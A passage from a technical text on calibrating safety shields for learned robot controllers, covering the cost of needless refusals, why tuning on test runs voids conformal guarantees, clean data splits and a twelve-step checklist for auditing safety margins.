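The formula also treats every decision separately. A single needless refusal may delay the robot by a second, but many in the same place can stop it altogether. The filter on the world model's latent refused 30% of safe random actions, and 61% of the planner's episodes with a reachable goal ended with the ball stopped. Harm can also be worse than the formula suggests, because a fall ends the run and forfeits all later reward. A single R can't reflect that hitting a person is worse than hitting a wall.

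Finally, the formula assumes that refusing is always safe. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements, stresses that an alarm is useful only if it comes while an effective intervention is still possible. Whether acting on it is worthwhile also depends on how common failures are and on the consequences of intervening or not. The paper uses the false-alarm rate measured on held-out runs rather than the target rate. A designer should likewise use the measured miss rate when there are enough unsafe examples to estimate it.

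### Why tuning on the test runs voids the guarantee

A designer who compares many settings and keeps the best one may be choosing one that was just lucky in testing. Suppose 20 shields each fail in 6% of runs, and the designer tests each of them in 50 separate runs. Any one shield has a 4.5% chance of completing its 50 runs without a failure. If it does, the usual 95% bound puts its failure rate at 5.8% or less. That is wrong, but a 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 shields has 50 clean runs is 60%, so if the designer reports only that shield, the bound will be wrong much more often than 5% of the time.

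Tuning on the calibration data undermines the conformal guarantee in the same way.

How much it matters that a setting was tuned on the test runs depends on what the designer wants to conclude. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language classifiers and found that choosing settings on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark. But in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main comparison, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed. One reason is that the best setting on the test data was often also the best on separate validation data. This suggests that a ranking of shields may survive some tuning on the test runs. The same reassurance does not extend to a bound on rare failures, because one or two lucky runs can change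 the bound.

A clean procedure uses four sets of episodes:

1. Training data fit the world model, the encoder and the score.
2. Tuning data serve to compare designs and choose α, for example with the cost formula.
3. Calibration data set the final threshold for the one chosen design.
4. Test data measure the finished shield once.

Mootz and colleagues split their 3,000 episodes this way, with 1,600 for training, 400 for development, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. They generated the last 1,000 episodes only after fixing all models and settings. They kept each episode in one set, because neighbouring steps of the same episode are so similar that splitting them between sets would leak information.

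Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* that with separate tuning and calibration data, the average guarantee holds no matter how many designs the designer compared. The designer uses the threshold found during tuning only to rank the designs, then discards it. If the finished shield fails its test and the designer changes the margin, the test episodes become tuning data, and the new version needs fresh test episodes.

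If unsafe examples are too scarce for a separate tuning set, the designer can fix m candidates in advance and calibrate each at α/m, as *Dual-Frontier* (2026) describes. The designer can then choose freely among them, by the union bound. With five candidates and α = 5%, each needs a miss rate of 1%, which requires at least 99 unsafe examples instead of 19. If a system picks a different predictor for each new case, *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a way to recalibrate it, as long as the selection rule doesn't use the calibration data.

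When the agent learns, the random seed is another source of chance. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seed used for tuning, and they recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. A shield that is updated during operation to permit more states needs fresh data at every update. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch to propose a larger set of permitted states and another to certify it, and replaces the old shield only if the new set passes.

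Baselines need the same care. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot and colleagues compared their adaptive method with the fixed threshold that they had seen balance safety and performance best. This choice favours the fixed threshold, so it doesn't weaken their result. But anyone deploying a threshold chosen this way needs new runs to estimate its violation rate.

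### A checklist for auditing a margin

The order of these checks matters, because a problem in an early one can make the later measurements meaningless.

1. Write down the guarantee in one sentence. It should state whether it covers one decision or a whole episode, and whether it holds for every action, with high probability over the data, or only on average.
2. Find the assumption that determines the size of the margin, such as an error bound, a minimum transition probability or the resemblance between old and new cases. Ask what evidence supports it and which conditions that evidence leaves out.
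3. List every margin in the system and the error that each one covers. Include informal ones, such as a braking distance that someone rounded up. If two margins cover the same error, the designer has counted it twice. The switching rule of Huriot and colleagues, for example, adds a margin from past prediction errors to a fixed buffer that also protects against errors in the learned safety value.
4. Check the order in which the designer added the margins. Suppose calibration requires subtracting 12 cm from every predicted distance. If the designer subtracts a 5 cm buffer before calibrating, the calibrated correction falls to 7 cm and the total stays at 12. If the designer adds the buffer afterwards, the total is 17 cm.
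5. Confirm that the designer used the same margin to compute the recoverable states. Otherwise the shield can refuse its own backup.
6. Ask how many settings the designer tried and on which episodes. If the calibration or test episodes influenced the choice, collect new ones.
7. Measure the miss rate separately for each kind of hazard, and give the number of examples next to each rate. No misses in 20 examples still allow a miss rate of 14% at the 95% confidence level.
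8. Measure the refusal rate at the planned miss rate, and compare it with that of another shield at the same miss rate. If both refuse many safe actions, look for missing information before loosening the threshold.
9. Run the whole system with the agent that will use it. Record backup use, stopped episodes, violations, and how often the shield relies on a fallback rule outside its guarantee. If a simulator is available, also measure the reward lost compared with a shield built on the true model.
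10. Make the margin somewhat larger and somewhat smaller, and repeat the measurements on tuning data. A setting just short of a sudden change, such as a passage closing, needs more room or a different route.
11. Work out the cost ratio R for which the setting would be the best choice, and ask the people who bear the harm and the delay whether they accept it.
12. Decide in advance what evidence will widen or narrow the margin during operation. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence that the barrier condition no longer holds and raises an alarm, with a limit on the probability of a false alarm. Choose the response to such an alarm before the robot starts work, and test that it still works from the states in which the alarm is likely to occur.
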